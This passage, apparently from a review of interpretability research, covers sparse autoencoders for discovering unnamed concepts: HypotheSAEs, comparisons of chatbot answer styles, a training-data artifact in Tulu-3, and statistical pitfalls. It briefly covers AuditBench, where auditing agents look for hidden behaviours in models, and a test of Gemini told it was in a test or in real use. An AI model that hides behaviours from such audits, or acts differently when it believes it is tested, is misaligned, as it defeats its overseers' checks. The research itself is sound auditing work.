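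False leads waste an auditor's time and reduce its accuracy. In *AuditBench*, one tool steered the target model towards honesty and showed the agent its answers with and without steering. The steered model often claimed to have faults that it didn't have, and the agent spent its effort investigating them. The agent's success rate was 22.3% with this tool, compared with 35.5% with chat alone. Tools that read activations without changing them can also mislead. In Cywiński and colleagues' gender test, a method similar to the logit lens sometimes returned words for both genders, which could lead the auditor to the wrong answer.

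## Which method finds concepts nobody has named in advance?

Most of the tests on which SAEs lost to simpler methods began with a concept researchers had chosen, such as harmful intent or coffee. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are better suited to cases where a researcher has a question but doesn't know which concept will answer it.

### Known and unknown concepts

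A concept can be unknown in this sense and still be familiar. For example, an editor knows what surprise is but may not know whether it makes people click on headlines.

Peng and colleagues divide the published results by whether the researcher supplies the concept or is trying to discover it. SAEs have mostly done worse than simpler methods at concept detection, steering and unlearning, where the researcher supplies the concept. The paper cites two successes at discovering concepts. One is a method for finding what predicts an outcome, such as clicks on a headline, and the other is Anthropic's work on how a model carries out a task. When a model added 36 and 59, for instance, the Anthropic researchers found one latent for adding roughly 40 and roughly 50 and another for a units digit of 5, which together give 95. Hardly anyone would have thought of training a probe for the first of these.

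Peng and colleagues think SAEs do well at finding unnamed concepts because their list of concepts is short enough to search and specific enough to be informative. A latent for animals in general, for example, couldn't have shown that a model had planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". Mistakes also matter less than they do in detection, because a latent that misses half its examples can still suggest the right idea. Once a researcher has a named candidate, she can label the texts for it directly and stop using the latent.

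However, checking the candidates removes false leads but doesn't find missed concepts. Suppose a property occurs in 10% of one set of texts and 5% of another, and its latent is active on half of the texts that have it and on no others. The latent is then active on 5% of the first set and 2.5% of the second, so a search for differences above 3 percentage points will miss it. Direct labelling would reveal the full five-point difference, but only if someone thought to look for that property.

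Some results also don't fit the argument's distinction between known and unknown concepts. In *AuditBench*, agents had to discover behaviours that nobody had described to them, and SAEs hardly helped, while several text-only tools did well. Conversely, Rakuten uses SAE probes to detect personal data, a concept it had named in advance. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may be useful for known concepts too. Their paper was titled *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* in 2025, and the current title drops the second half. They also acknowledge that someone could accept their distinction and still think the most important problems, such as steering, involve known concepts. The same five researchers developed the headline method, so its success isn't independent support for their argument.

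### From two sets of texts to a list of hypotheses

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses an SAE to find how one chatbot's answers differ from those of its competitors. A "reader" model, separate from the chatbots, processes the answers, and the SAE identifies concepts in the reader's activations.

Jiang and colleagues ran each answer through Llama 3.3 70B and used an SAE that Goodfire had trained on layer 50. The SAE has 65,536 latents, and 61,521 of them already had labels. For each latent, they kept the highest activation across the answer's tokens, so an answer of any length became a list of 65,536 numbers.

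They then calculated the share of answers in which each latent was active. If a latent is active in 300 of 1,000 answers from Grok-4 and in 150 of 1,000 from the next-highest model, the difference is 15 percentage points. A large difference indicates something distinctive about Grok-4 because the comparison is with the next-highest model, not the average. The researchers kept the 200 latents with the largest differences and ignored any difference below 3 points.

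The existing labels were often poor, so a language model wrote new ones, each from ten texts that activated the latent and ten that didn't. It then merged overlapping latents into at most ten hypotheses, each specific enough to check against a single answer. A language model judge read every answer and recorded which of the hypothesized properties it had. The researchers counted a hypothesis as valid if the judged frequencies differed by more than 1 point.

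They used this method to compare Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro with nine other models each, on 1,000 chat prompts. According to the judge, Grok-4 offered further help 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, which came second. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with a phrase such as "Of course!" 51 points more often than any other model. GPT-OSS-120B's answers contained malformed characters 35 points more often, though the cause could be how the text was saved rather than the model.

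### Testing a hypothesis on new data

The judge read the same answers the hypotheses came from, so its verdicts check the labels but don't show whether the differences would appear in new answers. Jiang and colleagues ran a better test on Tulu-3, an open model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. They searched 10,000 prompts and responses from its training data for latents in the prompts that tended to occur with particular latents in the responses.

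To measure how strongly two latents *i* and *j* go together, they used normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = ln[*p*(*i*,*j*) / (*p*(*i*) *p*(*j*))] / −ln *p*(*i*,*j*)

Here *p*(*i*,*j*) is the share of examples in which both latents are active. NPMI is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they only occur together. Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts are in Croatian, 20 are full of emojis, and all 10 Croatian texts are among the 20. Then NPMI is ln(0.01/0.0002) / −ln 0.01, or about 0.85. Pairs with high values are often uninteresting, such as "dog" and "pet", so the researchers kept only pairs whose labels differed in meaning.

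In the Tulu-3 data, prompts that activated latents for maths, lists and the typesetting language LaTeX tended to have responses that activated latents for hope. When the researchers read the examples, they found maths problems whose answers contained "I hope it is correct". The phrase came from a formatting instruction for the model that had generated the data. Through further comparisons, they found five features of prompts that might trigger the phrase.

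The researchers then wrote new prompts that varied these five features. Tulu-3 had learned to produce the phrase when a question had several parts and involved a character, while the standard chat version of Llama 3.1 8B never produced it. Tulu-3 also used the phrase on some coding questions, so the subject didn't have to be maths, although maths was one of the original clues. Jiang and colleagues had also used a language model to look for correlations in the training data, but it hadn't found this one.

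### Is this better than asking a language model?

The main method, HypotheSAEs, comes from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025). It trains the SAE on text embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole text, instead of on activations at single tokens. It then selects the latents that best predict the outcome, for example with LASSO, a regression that sets most of its coefficients to exactly zero. If two latents carry nearly the same information, LASSO tends to keep only one, which reduces repetition in the final list. A language model names each selected latent by comparing texts that activate it strongly with texts that don't activate it.

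On artificial data with known answers, HypotheSAEs beat the baselines by at least 0.06 in F1. This score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the texts that fit a proposed hypothesis agree with those that fit the known answer it was matched to. On real data, Movva and colleagues report about twice as many statistically significant findings as the baselines, using between a tenth and a hundredth of the compute of recent methods based on language models. The baselines included prompting a language model, topic models and counts of short word sequences. Another baseline selected coordinates of the embeddings directly, without an SAE. This comparison is the most informative because it shows that the advantage doesn't come from the embeddings alone.

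Jiang and colleagues built two baselines in which a language model described how answers to the same prompt differed. In one, the model then summarised the descriptions, and in the other it grouped them into clusters. The table shows how many tokens each method used.

| Comparison | SAE | Summaries | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
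| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B, the model it was fine-tuned from | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a note saying that it was in a test or in real use | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The saving is largest in the first row because the SAE encodes each answer once, whereas the baselines reread the answers for every comparison. Token counts are only a rough measure of cost, because the price per token may differ between models. In the first row, 2.4 million of the SAE method's tokens went through the 70-billion-parameter reader, while the baselines mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The counts also exclude SAE training.

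On average, the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences than those from the language-model baselines. When one model was compared with many, more of the SAE's hypotheses passed the judge's check, and together they covered more of that model's distinctive answers. When only two sets of answers were compared, the methods were about equally reliable, and the SAE's coverage was similar or slightly worse. The SAE tended to find specific habits, such as asking clarifying questions, while the baselines proposed broader faults, such as flawed reasoning.

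For simple differences, asking a language model works at least as well as using an SAE. In one test, each method had to find the difference between descriptions of films in one genre and descriptions of other films, and was scored on how closely its answer matched the genre. GPT-5, given both sets of texts and asked for the main difference, scored 0.90 out of 1, and the SAE's top latents scored 0.75. When the difference was the tone of a chatbot's answers, GPT-5 scored 0.78 and the SAE 0.80. The SAE's score was based on five latents and GPT-5's on a single sentence, which probably helped the SAE.

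Asking a language model to find patterns is less reliable when the pattern is rare. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with an artificial correlation, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary texts. The SAE method recovered the correlations. A language model given the whole collection found them only when the texts were in certain orders.

Ordinary text embeddings mostly group texts by subject. On 1,000 solutions to school maths problems, they produced clusters about money, time and counting objects. When the researchers used only the 500 SAE latents with labels closest to "step by step reasoning", the clusters reflected how the solutions were written, for example with "First" and "Then" or with "so" and "since". However, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier account of the same project, reports that neither SAEs nor ordinary embeddings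 could group tweets by sentiment or emotion.

SAEs also generally matched or beat embeddings at searching for texts with a given property. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an embedding returned a text about loops, while the SAE returned one that was stuck in a loop. The user names the concept in this task, so this success also doesn't fit Peng and colleagues' division.

### How discoveries go wrong

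With tens of thousands of latents, some will differ between two sets of texts by chance. If none of the 61,521 labelled latents really differed and a researcher tested each at the usual 5% level, about 3,000 would still appear to differ. A search for pairs can produce even more false positives, since 65,536 latents form about two billion pairs.

One remedy is to choose a few latents using half of the texts and test them on the other half. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) instead recommends generating and testing hypotheses on a large scale. If the SAE was trained on other texts, its concepts were fixed before the researcher saw her data, so she knows how many hypotheses she is testing and can correct for that number. The simplest correction divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For 61,521 latents, the resulting threshold is below one in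 a million, and many real but modest differences will fail to meet it.

Long lists are also hard for people to use. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) therefore merges latents into a smaller number of broad topics, but this loses some of the detail that makes SAEs useful.

A latent's activity can really differ between two sets of texts even if its label is misleading. When Jiang and colleagues rewrote chatbot answers in an "organised" tone, the latent that changed most had a label about question-and-answer transitions in educational content. The earlier account lists the top three, and the third label is about the Qt software framework and other technical terms that begin with Q. These labels may have come up because the rewritten answers contained "Q:" and "A:". *Beyond Top Words* (2026) checks labels with a version of the detection scoring described earlier, but a wrong label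 can still pass if the language model that writes it and the one that tests it misread the texts in the same way.

According to the earlier account, many apparent correlations between pairs of latents come from bad labels or from one token that activates both. Finding the meaningful pairs required reading the examples.

A correctly labelled difference can also be specific to the sample. One SAE trained on speeches in Congress has a latent for people named Katie or Kathryn. If this latent predicted a speaker's party, it would probably be because of a few individuals, and the pattern might not hold in the next Congress. Similarly, if one party's speeches in the sample came mostly from years when Congress was debating the postal service, a postal latent would predict party without revealing a difference between the parties. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with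 Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs to account for factors like the year when selecting latents, but the researcher has to think of those factors first.

### Why a probe or lens finds less

A probe needs labels, but a researcher can label each answer by the model that wrote it, Grok-4 or GPT-5, without naming any concept. The trained probe would return one direction that mixes offers of help, requests for context and every other difference that helps to separate the two sets. She would have to read the highest-scoring answers and guess what they have in common. An SAE gives her a separate score for each latent, so she can test each one alone.

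A lens scores each concept separately, so one could in principle compare average lens scores across two sets of texts. But its concepts are limited to tokens, and a phrase such as "asks for more context before answering" is not a token, though "clarify" might be. The template lens can include phrases, but only from a list someone has prepared. A lens also ranks words by how disposed the model is to output them, so it may miss a table in the text if the reader model represents the table without being disposed to output "table".

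### Images, proteins and DNA

The vocabulary is a more serious limit for networks that don't produce words. An image classifier outputs a score for each class, so a lens built from its last layer could return only class names. A DNA model predicts the four letters of the genetic code, and a protein model predicts amino acids. A lens might show which amino acid the protein model predicts, but it has no entry for a structure that keeps a protein stable in heat. Peng and colleagues cite work in which SAE latents from a protein model predicted heat stability.

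*A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* applies an SAE to the DNA model Evo 2. Structural variants are large insertions, deletions and similar changes in a genome, and the software that looks for them sometimes reports changes that aren't there. The researchers collected activations for the DNA on either side of 40,437 reported variants. They then used odds ratios to find latents that were active more often near real variants than near false ones, or the reverse. If a latent is active for 30 of 100 real variants and 10 of 100 false ones, its odds ratio is (30/70) / (10/90), or about 3.9. Naming such a latent is harder than naming one for text, because most people can't tell what several stretches of DNA have in common by reading them.

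*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) is a small image study with a careful validation plan. The network it examines sorts photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. Near its output, the network represents each image as a 7 × 7 grid with 768 numbers in each cell. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on these cells, ranked the latents by strength and, for each of the top 100, looked at the 50 image patches that activated it most. Some latents seemed to represent landing gear, the struts between a biplane's wings, or the windows of airliners as opposed to those of business jets.

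Sharma then tested eight of them in two ways. To test whether the patch of the image that activated the latent mattered, he blurred it and checked whether the classifier's score for the correct aircraft fell more than when he blurred a random patch. To test whether the latent itself mattered, he set it to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing a random latent. As a further control, he passed the activation through the SAE without changing any latent, which separates the effect of the latent from the effect of imperfect reconstruction.

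Sharma concludes that the SAE found partly interpretable features relevant to the classifier's decisions, but that some latents respond to several things and the evidence for a class is often spread over many latents and patches. The study supports only a modest claim. He chose the eight latents partly because they were easy to interpret, so they don't show how many of the 8,192 are meaningful. He also tested each latent on the same 50 patches he had used to name it, so the results don't show whether the name fits other images.

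Some of the names look doubtful. One latent seemed to represent the rear landing gear, with some activity around the engines, but all of its top patches came from Boeing 737s, so it may represent that aircraft rather than landing gear in general. Sharma described another as the cockpit area of old warplanes, but 78% of its top patches came from the DHC-1, a training aircraft.
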